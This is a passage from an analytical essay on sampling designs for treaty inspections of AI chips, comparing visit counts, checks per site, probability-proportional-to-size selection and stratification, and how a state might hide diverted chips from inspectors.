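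The burden on operators looks small. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent, operators in the example country would already replace about 18,000 chips a year, so 300 requests would add less than 2 percent. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that BIS could lend replacement chips while the originals are away. But their 0.45 percent figure comes from older chips, and in an NVL72 rack the operator would probably have to remove a tray of four chips to send one. Under a treaty between rivals, a state might also refuse to reinstall a chip that had spent days in a foreign embassy, so a jointly staffed depot would be easier to accept.

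Return requests work only from list to floor, so they cannot find undeclared chips. They also don't establish where a chip was when the request arrived. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the short deadline helps to confirm that the chip was already in the country, which is what matters for an export rule. Under a treaty on declared sites, inspectors also need to know whether the chip was at its declared site. If the example country had moved 40,000 chips to a secret building a few hours' drive away, about three of the 300 requests a year would fall on those chips, and the state could send them from there. For this kind of diversion, f is close to 1. Joint monitoring of a site's gates could lower f if every requested chip had to leave through them, because the state would have to bring a diverted chip in past the cameras before sending it out.

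## Is it better to visit more sites or check more chips at each?

This question doesn't arise with return requests, because inspectors draw chips without choosing buildings. But someone has to visit a hall to confirm that a chip declared there is present. The example country's treaty allows 20 visits a year. Inspectors with time for 300 checks could read 15 chips at each of 20 sites, or save on travel and read 150 at each of two. The 20-site plan is never worse at detecting a loss and is often far better, so the reason to visit fewer sites is lower cost.

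### The chance of a visit times the chance of a find

Let v_i be the chance that inspectors visit site i in a given year, and d_i the share of its chips that are missing. As before, m random checks there find the loss with probability q_i = 1 − (1 − d_i)^m, so inspectors catch the state at that site with probability v_i × q_i. The state escapes only if it escapes at every site, so for a country with K sites

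P ≈ 1 − (1 − v_1 q_1) × (1 − v_2 q_2) × … × (1 − v_K q_K)

An honest site has q = 0, so its bracket equals 1 and doesn't change the result. If checks accept a share f of fakes, d_i becomes d_i(1 − f). If the state has emptied four small sites and inspectors visit 20 sites chosen with equal probability, each emptied site has v = 0.2 and q = 1. The formula then gives 1 − 0.8^4, or 59 percent, compared with an exact figure of 60 percent.

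The small error arises because the formula treats visits to different sites as independent events. When the number of visits is fixed, the error can be large if many sites have losses. Suppose each of 100 sites is missing 1 percent of its chips, and inspectors make 150 checks at each of two sites. The formula gives a 79 percent chance of finding a loss, mainly because independent 2 percent chances of visiting each site would leave inspectors with no visits in 13 percent of years. Inspectors who always make two visits find a loss 95 percent of the time.

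In that case it is better to count by visits. Sergeant (2012), in *Important formulae for surveillance*, gives a suitable formula for animal diseases, with herds in the place of data centers. Let p be the share of sites with missing chips and q the chance of finding the loss at one of them. Each of n visits succeeds with probability pq, so

P ≈ 1 − (1 − pq)^n

When every site is missing 1 percent of its chips, p is 1. Twenty visits with 15 checks each (q = 0.14) and two visits with 150 checks each (q = 0.78) both give a 95 percent chance of detection. For the four emptied sites, the formula gives 56 percent instead of the exact 60 percent because it assumes inspectors can draw the same site twice. The table gives exact chances for several ways to split 300 checks.

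| Sites × checks at each | Spread: 1 percent gone from every site | Single site: 10 percent gone from one large site | Emptied sites: four small sites empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 150 | 95% | 2% | 8% |
| 10 × 30 | 95% | 10% | 35% |
| 20 × 15 | 95% | 16% | 60% |
| 60 × 5 | 95% | 25% | 98% |
| 100 × 3 | 95% | 27% | 100% |

Checking more chips at a site soon adds little. At the large site missing 10 percent of its chips, tripling the checks from 15 to 45 raises the chance of finding a missing chip during a visit from 79 to 99 percent. With 20 visits, though, the overall chance rises only from 16 to 20 percent, and it can't go higher because 20 visits have only a 20 percent chance of including that site. Each extra visit, up to the hundredth, adds a full percentage point to the chance of reaching the site.

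The result in the bottom row is still poor for the single large site, even though inspectors visit every site. That site holds a tenth of the country's chips but gets only three of the 300 checks. Inspectors can correct this by giving larger sites more checks or a higher chance of a visit.

### Two targets instead of one

Vets who survey livestock for disease have the same problem, since animals in one herd tend to fall ill together. They set two design prevalences, which are the lowest levels of disease the survey must be able to detect. One is the share of herds infected, and the other is the share of animals infected within a herd.

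*Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* gives an example of the two targets. The Irish plan assumes that 30 percent of the animals in an infected herd are infected and aims for 95 percent confidence at both levels, which means testing nine animals per herd. Vets need to test 62 herds in each control zone if 5 percent of herds are infected and nine herds if 30 percent are, but they test nine animals per herd in both cases.

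The number of chips to check on each visit depends on the share missing from an affected site, and the number of visits depends on the share of sites affected. A treaty that requires only the detection of a 1 percent loss specifies neither share. In the example country, inspectors need 52 visits to sites chosen with equal probability, with one check at each, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of four emptied small sites. For the same chance of finding a 10 percent loss at one large site, they need 96 visits with 44 checks at each.

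Meeting a single overall target can also make a survey seem more reliable than it is when cases are clustered. *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* sets out a survey for a fatal brain disease of deer. A country tests 3,000 animals, 30 in each of 100 areas, to detect a national prevalence of 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The plan also sets targets for each stage, of 3 percent of areas affected and 10 percent of animals infected within them. If the disease is spread evenly, 3,000 tests have a 95 percent chance of detecting a prevalence of 0.1 percent. But if the same number of sick animals are all in 1 percent of the areas, where a tenth of the animals are infected, the chance falls to about 62 percent in a country with many more than 100 areas.

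These methods are in regular use. *A meta-analysis-guided sampling plan* uses Cameron and Baldock's two-stage formulas to calculate how many villages to visit and how many animals to test in each for 14 diseases in India.

### How alike are chips at the same site?

Inspectors may also want to estimate how many chips are missing, which requires a different calculation. For estimates, survey theory mainly uses the intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), to choose between visiting more sites and checking more chips at each. It measures how alike the units in one cluster are. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, defines it as the variance between clusters divided by the sum of the variances between and within clusters.

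To apply this to chips, we can score each one 0 if it is present and 1 if it is missing. If every site is missing 1 percent of its chips, ρ is 0, because knowing a chip's site doesn't help predict whether it is missing. If four sites are empty and the others are full, ρ is 1, because knowing a chip's site shows whether it is missing. If one large site is missing 10 percent of its chips, ρ is 0.09 when each site is weighted by its number of chips.

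The cost of drawing similar chips is the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is again the number of checks per site. D is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate, compared with the same number of checks drawn from the whole country. In its simple form it applies if sites are equal in size or if larger sites have proportionally higher chances of a visit. Dividing the number of checks by D gives the number of independent checks that would be equally informative. At ρ = 0.09, 300 checks over 20 sites are worth about 132 independent ones, and 300 checks over two sites are worth about 21. At ρ = 1 they are worth 20 and two, one for each site.

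Even modest correlations matter when m is large. Stevenson describes a survey to estimate the share of households still using a donated cooking stove. If ρ is 0.20 and all 75 households in each chosen village take part, D is 15.8. The survey then needs 96 villages, or 7,200 households, instead of the roughly 450 that would be enough if researchers could draw households from the whole province.

Nobody has measured ρ for missing chips. In surveys of people it is usually low. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, found an average of 0.06 across selected indicators from 48 surveys, and Stevenson calls values above 0.4 uncommon. Chips that fail and never get recorded are probably scattered, which would keep ρ near 0. Chips removed in bulk are clustered. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, thousands of replicas replaced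 servers that had left together, so a value of 0.5 or more seems plausible for deliberate diversion.

### The cheapest split for an estimate

Let c1 be the cost of one more visit and c2 the cost of one more check. Inspectors who make n visits with m checks at each spend n(c1 + m·c2), and the variance of their estimate is proportional to D/(nm). They want the lowest variance for their money, so they should minimise the product of the two:

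(c1 + m·c2) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

If this is multiplied out, only two terms depend on m. One is c1(1 − ρ)/m, which falls as m grows because more checks share the cost of each visit. The other is c2·ρ·m, which rises because each further check at the same site adds less information. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of checks per site is

m = √((c1/c2) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If a visit costs 400 times as much as a check, the best number of chips to check per site, m, is 20 at ρ = 0.5 and about 200 at ρ = 0.01. The total budget does not appear in the formula. It determines only how many sites to visit, as Yansaneh points out in *Overview of sample design issues for household surveys*.

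Moderate errors in m raise the standard error only slightly. Aliaga and Ren calculated that a survey in Haiti, which took 33 women per cluster when the optimum was 13, had a standard error only 11 percent higher than it could have been. For chips, ρ is much more uncertain. If inspectors plan for ρ = 0.01 and check 200 chips per site when ρ is really 0.5, their standard error is 17 percent higher than it needs to be. If they plan for 0.5 and check 20 when ρ is really 0.01, it is 67 percent higher. Checking about 60 chips per site would limit the excess to 3 percent in the first case and 17 percent in the second.

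Survey designers can usually take ρ from an earlier survey instead of guessing it, but inspectors have no record of past diversions. A state that knows the design can also set ρ by choosing where to take chips. If it learns that inspectors check 200 chips at each of a few sites, it can take chips from only one building.

### Why detection needs its own answer

The classical formula minimises the average error of an estimate, and every check helps reduce that error, whether or not the chip is there. Detection requires finding only one missing chip, so once 40 checks have made that almost certain, another 160 improve the estimate but barely raise the chance of detection.

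The classical formula can also give the same answer for a loss spread across many small sites as for an equal loss at one large site, even though the chances of detecting them are very different. Suppose that 40 small sites are each missing 10 percent of their chips. The total loss is 40,000 chips and ρ is 0.09, the same as when one large site is missing 10 percent, so the formula gives 63 checks per site in both cases. But 20 equal-chance visits with 15 checks each would detect the loss at the small sites more than 99.9 percent of the time and the loss at the large site 16 percent of the time.

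If the aim is to detect a loss at a few sites, the cheapest m is the one that buys the most detection per unit of cost, which means minimising

(c1 + m·c2) / (1 − (1 − d)^m)

where d is the share missing from an affected site. With visits again costing 400 times as much as checks, the best m is one check if the site is empty, eight if half its chips are gone, 37 if a tenth are gone and 193 if a hundredth are gone. AusVet's *2-Stage surveys for demonstration of freedom*, an online calculator from an animal-health company, solves the full version of this problem. The user enters a design prevalence for each stage, the relative costs and a target detection probability, and the calculator finds the cheapest combination of herds and animals.

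Visiting a single site is the cheapest plan in one situation, when inspectors know that every site is missing 1 percent of its chips. Then 300 checks at one site would detect the loss 95 percent of the time, at a cost equal to 700 checks including the visit. Twenty visits with 15 checks each would cost the equivalent of 8,300 checks and be no more likely to detect it. An inspectorate could hardly rely on the single-site plan, because a state that heard of it could take chips from only some sites.

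### What visits and checks cost

The ratio of 400 is an assumption. The nearest published figure comes from Grunewald's proposal for private auditors to check exported chips, *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. Grunewald estimates that if sites with more chips get more inspections, about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 per inspection. Grunewald treats this cost as an upper bound.

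The price per visit is more useful here than the number of visits. At Grunewald's rate per chip, the example country, with 4 million chips at 100 sites, would get 3,360 inspections a year, or nearly three a month at each site. A rate per chip seems better suited to many small buyers than to a country like this, where the number of sites matters more.

Nobody has published a cost per check. If an inspector's time costs $100 an hour, which is a guess, reading a serial number in one minute costs less than $2, and a visit costs 1,800 times as much. Opening a server and attesting a chip might take half an hour, or $50, so a visit would cost only 60 times as much as a check. For a site missing a tenth of its chips, the best number of checks per visit (m) for detection is 50 at the higher ratio and 21 at the lower one. Because a thirtyfold difference in cost changes the best m by a factor of only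 about two, 40 checks per visit is a reasonable choice without exact prices.

Visits between rival states would cost more than a commercial audit. Inspectors would need interpreters and time to travel, and the host would have to provide escorts. Operators would have to prepare documents and stop moving chips until the team left. These burdens would be much the same whether the team read 15 serial numbers or 150. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to verify rules on AI chips, rates physical inspection as deployable now but labour-intensive and hard to scale.

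Survey teams can reduce travel costs by visiting nearby sites one after another. Aliaga and Ren describe a cost model in which travel grows only with the square root of the number of sites, because the distance between stops shrinks as their number rises. Inspectors would find it harder to save this way, because if they always drove to the nearest site left on their list, the state could guess which operators to warn.

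Money probably isn't the main constraint, though. Grunewald's figures imply a price of about $50,000 per chip, so the example country's chips would be worth around $200 billion. Even if a treaty visit cost $50,000, more than 16 times Grunewald's figure, visiting each of the 100 sites once a year would cost $5 million. Trained staff may be scarcer. According to Grunewald, BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all the goods it controls, and has one export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australasia. States may also accept only a few visits because each one brings foreigners into a company's data halls.

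If a treaty fixes the number of visits at 20, inspectors gain nothing by making fewer, so they should use all 20 and then add checks at each site until more would barely help. Forty checks per site would bring the chance of finding a 10 percent loss at one large site to 19.7 percent, close to the 20 percent limit. At half an hour each, the forty checks would take 20 working hours, which a team of three could finish in a day. If every check meant switching off a tray of four chips, 160 chips would be off temporarily, or 1.6 percent of a small site and 0.04 percent of a large one.

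Inspectors could also check more sites without visiting them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a method in which trusted servers measure how long a chip takes to answer a signed message, which puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. They cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The method could cover every chip that is switched on and connected, but not chips in boxes, and a state could try to disguise the delays. It is also imprecise, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so an uncertainty of one millisecond in the round trip makes the distance uncertain by about 100 kilometres. Inspectors could therefore learn that chips had gone abroad, but not that they had moved to the next town.

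Checking more chips at a site becomes more valuable after one turns out to be missing. The detection formulas hold only if a mismatch always means a real loss, and AusVet's calculator requires either that or follow-up tests of every positive result. If the register is 90 days out of date, about one chip in 900 could be out of place for innocent reasons. Inspectors who found one mismatch could therefore stay and check 30 more chips at random. An honest site would have all 30 in place 97 percent of the time, while a site missing a tenth of its chips would have at least one of the 30 missing 96 percent of the time.

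## Should larger data centers be more likely to be visited?

Forty checks per visit will find most large losses at a site, but inspectors still have to decide which 20 sites to visit. Half of the example country's chips are in five sites. If every site had the same chance of being drawn, a sample of 20 would include none of those five in about one year out of three.

### A chance in proportion to size

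Survey designers usually make each site's chance of a visit proportional to its size, a method called probability proportional to size (PPS). Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz of the US Census Bureau developed the basic theory in 1943, according to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field. They sorted clusters into groups, drew one cluster from each group by PPS, and then sampled within it at a rate that gave every unit the same overall chance of selection. They wanted precise estimates. When clusters differ greatly in size but are equally likely to be drawn, the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include the big ones.

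If inspectors make n visits, site i holds N_i chips and the country holds N, the PPS chance of a visit is

v_i = n × N_i / N

For a large site in the example country, this gives 20 × 400,000 / 4,000,000, or 2, but a probability can't exceed 1. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, the manual for a sampling tool in a statistics program, limits each unit's share of the total to 1/n, where n is the number of units sampled. With 20 visits, the limit is 5 percent of the chips, and each large site holds 10 percent.

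Inspectors therefore visit the five large sites, which survey statisticians call certainty sites, every year. The other 15 visits go to the remaining 95 sites, which hold 2 million chips between them. Under the same formula, each medium site has a 15 × 80,000 / 2,000,000, or 60 percent, chance of a visit, and each small site has a 7.5 percent chance. If a medium site's chance had exceeded 100 percent, inspectors would have made it a certainty site too and repeated the calculation.

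In an average year, the team visits all five large sites, nine medium ones and six small ones. Those 20 sites hold about 70 percent of the country's chips, compared with 20 percent for an equal-chance draw.

Power seems to be less concentrated among real data centers. Suppose a single country contained all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database and inspectors chose 20 to visit, with probability proportional to power. Only Colossus 2, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana and Stargate Abilene would be certain to be visited. Meta's Prometheus would have a 91 percent chance and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta 86 percent.

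### Drawing along a list of chips

There are many ways to make a PPS draw. Hartley and Rao (1962), in *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities and without Replacement*, analyse one that needs only a list and a random number. Inspectors put the 95 sites in random order and keep a running total of their chips. They divide the 2 million chips by 15 visits to get a step of 133,333. Then they pick a random starting point within the first step and move along the list one step at a time, drawing whichever site they land on. With a starting point of 50,000, the list might begin like this:

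| Site, in random order | Chips | Running total | Landing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium site A | 80,000 | 80,000 | 50,000 |
| Small site B | 10,000 | 90,000 | |
| Medium site C | 80,000 | 170,000 | |
| Small site D | 10,000 | 180,000 | |
| Small site E | 10,000 | 190,000 | 183,333 |
| Medium site F | 80,000 | 270,000 | |
| Medium site G | 80,000 | 350,000 | 316,667 |

A medium site covers 80,000 places on the list, and the sample selects places at steps of 133,333, so the site has a 60 percent chance of being selected. No site is longer than a step, so none can be selected twice.

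The random order matters because a state that knew the order could exploit it. Suppose the 80 small sites were always listed consecutively in the same order. The first and the forty-first are exactly 400,000 chips apart, or three steps, so every starting point that selects one also selects the other. The fourteenth and the fifty-fourth are also selected together, and by almost the same starting points as the first pair. A state that emptied these four sites would face a 10 percent chance that at least one of them is visited. With a fresh random order, the chance is 27 percent.

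Inspectors could instead pick a chip at random 15 times and visit the sites that hold the chosen chips. The same site could be picked more than once, so a site's chance of a visit would no longer be proportional to its size, as a formula in *Semiparametric Efficient Inference under Non-Informative Complex Survey Designs* (Chiba and Morikawa, 2026) shows. A medium site's chance would fall from 60 to 46 percent, and the 15 draws would reach fewer than 13 different sites on average.

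### The same chance for every chip

PPS fits well with a fixed number of checks per visit. If inspectors check m chips at each site they draw, the chance that they check a particular chip is the chance of a visit multiplied by the chance of selection inside:

(n × N_i / N) × (m / N_i) = nm / N

The size of a site doesn't affect a chip's overall chance of being checked. A chip at a small site is less likely to be in a building that inspectors enter, but more likely to be among the chips they check there. Survey statisticians call such a design self-weighting. Alleva, Arbia and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial sampling design to improve the efficiency of the estimation*, propose one for measuring coronavirus infections. They add that it is easy to run, since every local team samples the same number of people and the cost is simple to work out in advance.

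In the example country, 15 visits with 15 checks each give every chip at a medium or small site about a 1 in 8,889 chance of being checked. Inspectors always visit the certainty sites, so to give chips there the same chance, they have to check 400,000 / 8,889, or 45, chips at each one. The year's total is 450 checks, half of them at the five large sites.

Only the three-to-one ratio of checks at large sites to checks at ordinary sites is fixed. Inspectors who want 40 checks at each ordinary site would make 120 at each large one, or 1,200 in all. At half an hour per check, a team of three would need two and a half working days at each large site.

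If every chip has an equal chance of being checked, the share of missing chips in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the whole country, without any reweighting. Detection doesn't require equal chances, so an inspectorate that cared only about finding a loss could make 45 checks at every data center it visited.

### What small sites lose

Suppose one large data center has lost 40,000 chips, 10 percent of its total. If larger data centers are more likely to be visited, this one is large enough that inspectors are certain to visit it, and 45 checks there find the loss with 99 percent probability. If every data center is equally likely to be visited, the probability of finding the loss is 16 percent.

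If the state empties four small sites instead, PPS does worse. Inspectors visit at least one of the four 27 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when every site has the same chance of selection. PPS covers chips well because it rarely selects sites with few of them. The state knows how many chips it has declared at each site, so it can work out that a given small site will be visited about once in 13 years. Keeping the formula secret would not help for long, since the state would notice which sites inspectors kept returning to.

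The state's best option is still worse under PPS than under equal chances. If all sites were equally likely to be visited, a state that wanted 40,000 chips would take them from one large site, and inspectors would have a 16 percent chance of catching it. Under PPS it would empty four small sites and face a 27 percent chance. If the state needed only 5,000 chips, the size of the hidden clusters that Scher and Thiergart worry about, it could take half the chips at one small site under PPS, with a 7.5 percent chance of detection. Under equal chances it would again do best to take them from a large site, where 15 checks are unlikely to detect so small a loss, and the chance would be only about 3 percent. More checks inside each site would raise the 3 percent but not the 7.5 percent.

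### Chips, computing capacity or power

The size in the formula can be the number of chips, computing capacity in H100e, or the power that the equipment can draw, and the choice changes the order of the sites. By Epoch AI's figures, New Carlisle can draw 1,037 megawatts and Abilene 824, so sampling by power would favour New Carlisle by about a quarter. Sampling by computing capacity would favour Abilene by about a quarter, since it has 1.019 million H100e against New Carlisle's 818,000. New Carlisle probably has many more chips than Abilene, because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips there, which are slower than Nvidia's newest.

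Measuring a data center's size by its number of chips is simplest, and it keeps the design self-weighting. But it gives old and new chips the same chance of being checked, while a state planning a secret training run would rather take the new ones. If size is measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), a site whose chips are each worth two H100s is twice as likely to be visited as a site with the same number of H100s. If inspectors check the same number of chips at each site, every unit of computing capacity has about the same chance of being checked. This seems the better choice for a treaty that limits computing capacity.

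H100e needs an agreed definition. Epoch AI divides a site's theoretical peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, because it believes most leading training runs use 8-bit numbers. Running a finished model often uses shorter numbers, and the same chips could rank differently in that format. Two states that make different chips might each prefer the format that makes their own sites look small.

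Power is a practical measure of size because outsiders can estimate it. Epoch AI counts the cooling units or their fans in satellite images, then uses the cooling capacity to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw. Dividing that by the power used by each chip and the equipment around it gives a rough number of chips. However, this is the number the building could hold, so a half-filled hall would look as large as a full one.

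### Errors and understatement

If inspectors misjudge a data center's size, the sample is still valid as long as they know the chance they actually gave each site and use it to weight the results. The error only makes the sample somewhat less efficient, but it does change each site's chance of a visit. Epoch AI puts 80 percent of its power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If inspectors underestimated a medium site by that factor, its chance would fall from 60 to 43 percent, and if they overestimated it by that factor, its chance would rise to 83 percent.

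Moderate errors in a large site's listed size don't affect its chance of a visit, because every site listed above the limit is visited each year. Each of the five large sites would lose its guaranteed visit only if its listed size fell below 133,333 chips, a third of its true size.

Deliberate errors are more worrying, because the state supplies the list and can make a visit to a site less likely by declaring fewer chips there. Suppose it declares 20,000 chips at a medium site that really has 80,000. Three of every four chips on the floor would be undeclared, so a team that checked five randomly chosen chips against the list would find at least one undeclared chip with 99.9 percent probability. But the false declaration cuts the chance of a visit from 60 to 15 percent.

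Outside estimates of power can catch a state that greatly understates a site's size to make a visit less likely. Assuming that Epoch AI's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimate would be at least twice the true value for only about one honestly declared site in 240. A site whose estimated power was four times the declared figure would deserve a visit for that reason alone. Understating the site by a factor of 1.3 would be within the normal error, but it would lower the chance of a visit only from 60 to 47 percent.

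The estimates can also be missing or wrong. Epoch AI's model does not cover Amazon's standard building, which has no obvious cooling fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of chips. When researchers applied the wrong cooling model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building that size. As far as is known, neither company was trying to mislead anyone, whereas a state that expected satellite checks could design its buildings to defeat them.

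Inspectors could limit the damage by using the larger of the declared size and the outside estimate. Operators with spare cooling would get more visits than their chips justify, but they could reduce the number by letting inspectors see the empty halls.

### Raising the chances of small sites

Survey statisticians do not require a site's chance of selection to be strictly proportional to its size. In *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* (1949), Hansen and Hurwitz described selection with probability proportional to size (PPS) as "sometimes profitable" and showed how to find the chances that give the most precise estimate for a fixed cost. The usual compromise is to raise each size to a power below 1 before calculating the chances, which brings the chances of large and small sites closer together.

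The US Department of Agriculture's statistics agency has used this method to choose farms. Kott and Bailey explain in *The Theory and Practice of Maximal Brewer Selection with Poisson PRN Sampling* that a farm's best chance of selection is proportional to the uncertainty of its answer, which tends to grow with the farm's size, but more slowly. The power applied to size is usually between 1/2 and 1, and the statistician Ken Brewer thought 3/4 sensible for many surveys. In the example country, a power of 3/4 keeps the five large sites certain to be selected and gives medium sites a 47 percent chance and small ones 10 percent.

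The agency also gives every farm a second size of 1, calculates a chance of selection from each size, and uses the larger chance. This gives every farm a minimum chance, partly because a farm may turn out to grow a crop that the agency's records don't show. A data center could likewise have AI chips that it hasn't declared. An ordinary data center that declares no accelerators has a size of zero, so inspectors using PPS would never visit it unless it were given a minimum chance, even if the treaty required the state to list it.

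If every site in the example country had at least a 10 percent chance of a visit, small sites would get eight visits a year instead of six. Either the treaty would have to allow 22 visits, or inspectors would have to take two from the medium sites, lowering their chance from 60 to 47 percent. The second option would give almost the same result as Brewer's power of 3/4.

In *Strong profiling not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, a paper about airport screening, William Press makes a more radical case for the square root, a power of 1/2. Suppose one person in a crowd is guilty, person i with probability p_i, and each search falls on person i with probability q_i. If person i is guilty, finding them takes 1/q_i searches on average, so the expected number of searches is the sum of p_i/q_i over the whole crowd. That sum equals the size of the crowd when everyone is equally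 likely to be searched, and also when q_i equals p_i, since every term is then 1. It is smallest when q_i is proportional to the square root of p_i.

Suppose one of the 100 sites in the example country is missing chips, each site's chance of being that one is proportional to its size, and inspectors visit one site at a time. With visit probabilities proportional to size (PPS), they need 10 visits on average to find the site if it is large, 50 if it is medium and 400 if it is small. The site is small only a fifth of the time, but those cases bring the overall average to 100 visits, no better than with equal chances. With chances proportional to the square root of size, the average is 59, because inspectors make fewer repeat visits to large sites that have all their chips.

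The numbers don't apply directly to a treaty. Press's searchers forget whom they have already searched, but inspectors would not return to the same site within a year. Repeat visits are less wasteful for data centers, since a site that was complete last year may not be complete now. Press's probabilities are also fixed beforehand, whereas a state can look at the chances of a visit and decide where to put its chips. Probabilities based on suspicion about particular sites raise further problems. Still, the state's freedom to choose strengthens the case for giving small sites more than their proportional share.

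Press also found that searchers should look more often where they are more likely to overlook the guilty person. By the same arithmetic, if checks at one site catch a loss only a quarter of the time, inspectors should visit it twice as often as an equally suspect site where checks always catch a loss. A warehouse of boxed servers might therefore deserve a larger chance of a visit than its chip count alone would give it.

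The formula could also account for how many missing chips would matter. A state that wants 40,000 chips can get them from any medium or large site, so a large site is no more useful to it than a medium one. Inspectors could count each medium or large site as 40,000 chips and each small site as 10,000, then apply PPS as before. Each medium or large site would then have a 50 percent chance of a visit, and each small site 12.5 percent.

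The table compares the designs for a loss of 40,000 chips. Inspectors make 45 checks at each large site and 15 elsewhere, except in the first row, where they make 15 everywhere.

| Design | Chance of a visit: large / medium / small | 10 percent gone from one large site | Half gone from one medium site | Four small sites empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 20% / 20% / 20% | 16% | 20% | 60% |
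| PPS | 100% / 60% / 7.5% | 99% | 60% | 27% |
| PPS, with a minimum of 10 percent | 100% / 47% / 10% | 99% | 47% | 35% |
| Large sites every year, square root for the rest | 100% / 35% / 12% | 99% | 35% | 41% |
| PPS, with sizes capped at 40,000 | 50% / 50% / 12.5% | 50% | 50% | 42% |

A state that knows the design will choose the lowest number in its row, so the cap does best, at 42 percent. But under the cap, no site is certain to be visited. A state could take all 400,000 chips from a large site and have an even chance of avoiding a visit that year. Inspectors would be sure to notice under the three designs above it in the table. The cap also depends on a guess about how many chips matter. If the number is 5,000, every site in the country counts the same, so all have an equal chance of a visit, and inspectors need about 240 checks at each large site to find a loss of that size reliably.

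For a treaty concerned mainly with very large training runs, the best compromise seems to be visiting the largest sites every year and giving each of the others at least about a 10 percent chance of a visit. With this minimum, which takes two visits a year, a state using its safest option has a 35 percent chance of being caught instead of 27 percent. The square-root design also gives 35 percent, because the state's safest option is then to use half a medium site instead of four small ones.

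## Into which groups should sites be sorted before the draw?

Inspectors who visit the five large sites every year already treat them as a separate group, and they could divide the other 95 sites further. Survey statisticians call such groups strata. Each site belongs to exactly one stratum, and inspectors draw sites separately from each, with the number of visits fixed in advance.

Separate draws prevent inspectors from missing a whole group by chance. Suppose ten of the example country's small sites are the only ones in a remote province. Under PPS, each has a 7.5 percent chance of a visit, and in about 45 percent of years inspectors would visit none of them. If the province had its own draw with one visit, inspectors would go there every year.

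Strata can also make an estimate more precise. *Sampling Techniques* (Cochran, 1977) estimates the total population of 64 American cities, 19.6 million, from a sample of 24. A simple random sample has a standard error of 2.4 million. Separating the 16 largest cities from the other 48 and sampling both groups at the same rate cuts it to 1.4 million, and taking 12 cities from each group cuts it to 1.0 million. With the cities separated this way, only differences within each group add to the error.

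How much grouping sites improves an estimate depends on how well the groups predict what is being measured. Lynn (2018), in *The Advantage and Disadvantage of Implicitly Stratified Sampling*, treated 47,000 respondents to a British survey as a population and drew samples from it. Grouping people finely by age cut the standard error of the arthritis rate by 14 percent. It barely changed the error for the share who said religion made a great difference to their lives, because age predicts that only weakly. Nobody knows what predicts missing chips under a treaty, so any choice of groups relies on guesses about which sites a state would take them from.

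### New chips and old ones

Nvidia's chip generations include the A100, from 2020, Hopper (the H100 and H200), from late 2022, and Blackwell (the B200 and B300), from late 2024. The table totals the sales estimates in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which cover 2022 to October 2025 and include the versions Nvidia made for China. The last two columns show how 20 visits would be divided if the example country had the same mix of generations and each site held only one.

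| Nvidia generation | Share of chips | Share of computing capacity | Visits, by chips | Visits, by capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 11% | 3% | 2 | 1 |
| Hopper | 62% | 41% | 13 | 8 |
| Blackwell | 27% | 56% | 5 | 11 |

A state that wanted the capacity of 40,000 H100s would need about 127,000 A100s but only 15,800 B200s, which fit in 220 racks. The smaller number is also harder to detect. At a site with about 400,000 chips, 40,000 missing H100s would be 10 percent of the total, and inspectors would need 44 checks for a 99 percent chance of finding the loss. If 15,800 B200s were missing, or 4 percent, they would need about 115. Sites full of new chips should therefore get more checks per visit as well as more visits.

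The inspectors' work inside the hall also depends on the chip. Hopper chips typically come in servers of eight, while Epoch AI finds that most Blackwell chips are in racks of 72. Google's and Amazon's own chips come in other formats, and inspectors need records from a different maker to attest them. If an inspectorate draws separately for each generation, it knows in advance how many teams of each kind it will need.

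Sites with older chips still need some visits. According to IFP, a think tank in Washington, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used older Hopper chips, and companies have kept using older generations to train leading models for roughly four years.

The shares also change quickly. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, with twice as much total computing capacity. The average TPU shipped therefore became about a fifth more powerful in three months. If a treaty fixed the number of visits for each chip generation, inspectors would soon be checking the wrong chips.

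### Large companies and small rental firms

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about 25 percent. Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The remaining quarter belonged to specialist rental companies such as CoreWeave, AI developers such as xAI, and many smaller buyers.

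Nvidia's chips are spread more widely than that. Epoch AI estimates from company statements and analysts' figures that the five companies accounted for a little over 55 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. Their share of all capacity is higher because Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Nvidia's chips are probably easier to divert, since far more engineers can use them.

The main reason to group sites by operator is to ensure that inspectors visit both large companies and small or little-known ones, since it is unclear which pose the greater risk. Recent smuggling cases suggest that the small ones do, but these cases are an imperfect guide because smugglers hide chips from a government, whereas under a treaty the government may be the one hiding them. A government might find it easier to instruct one large company than forty small firms, though a large company has more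 employees who might talk.

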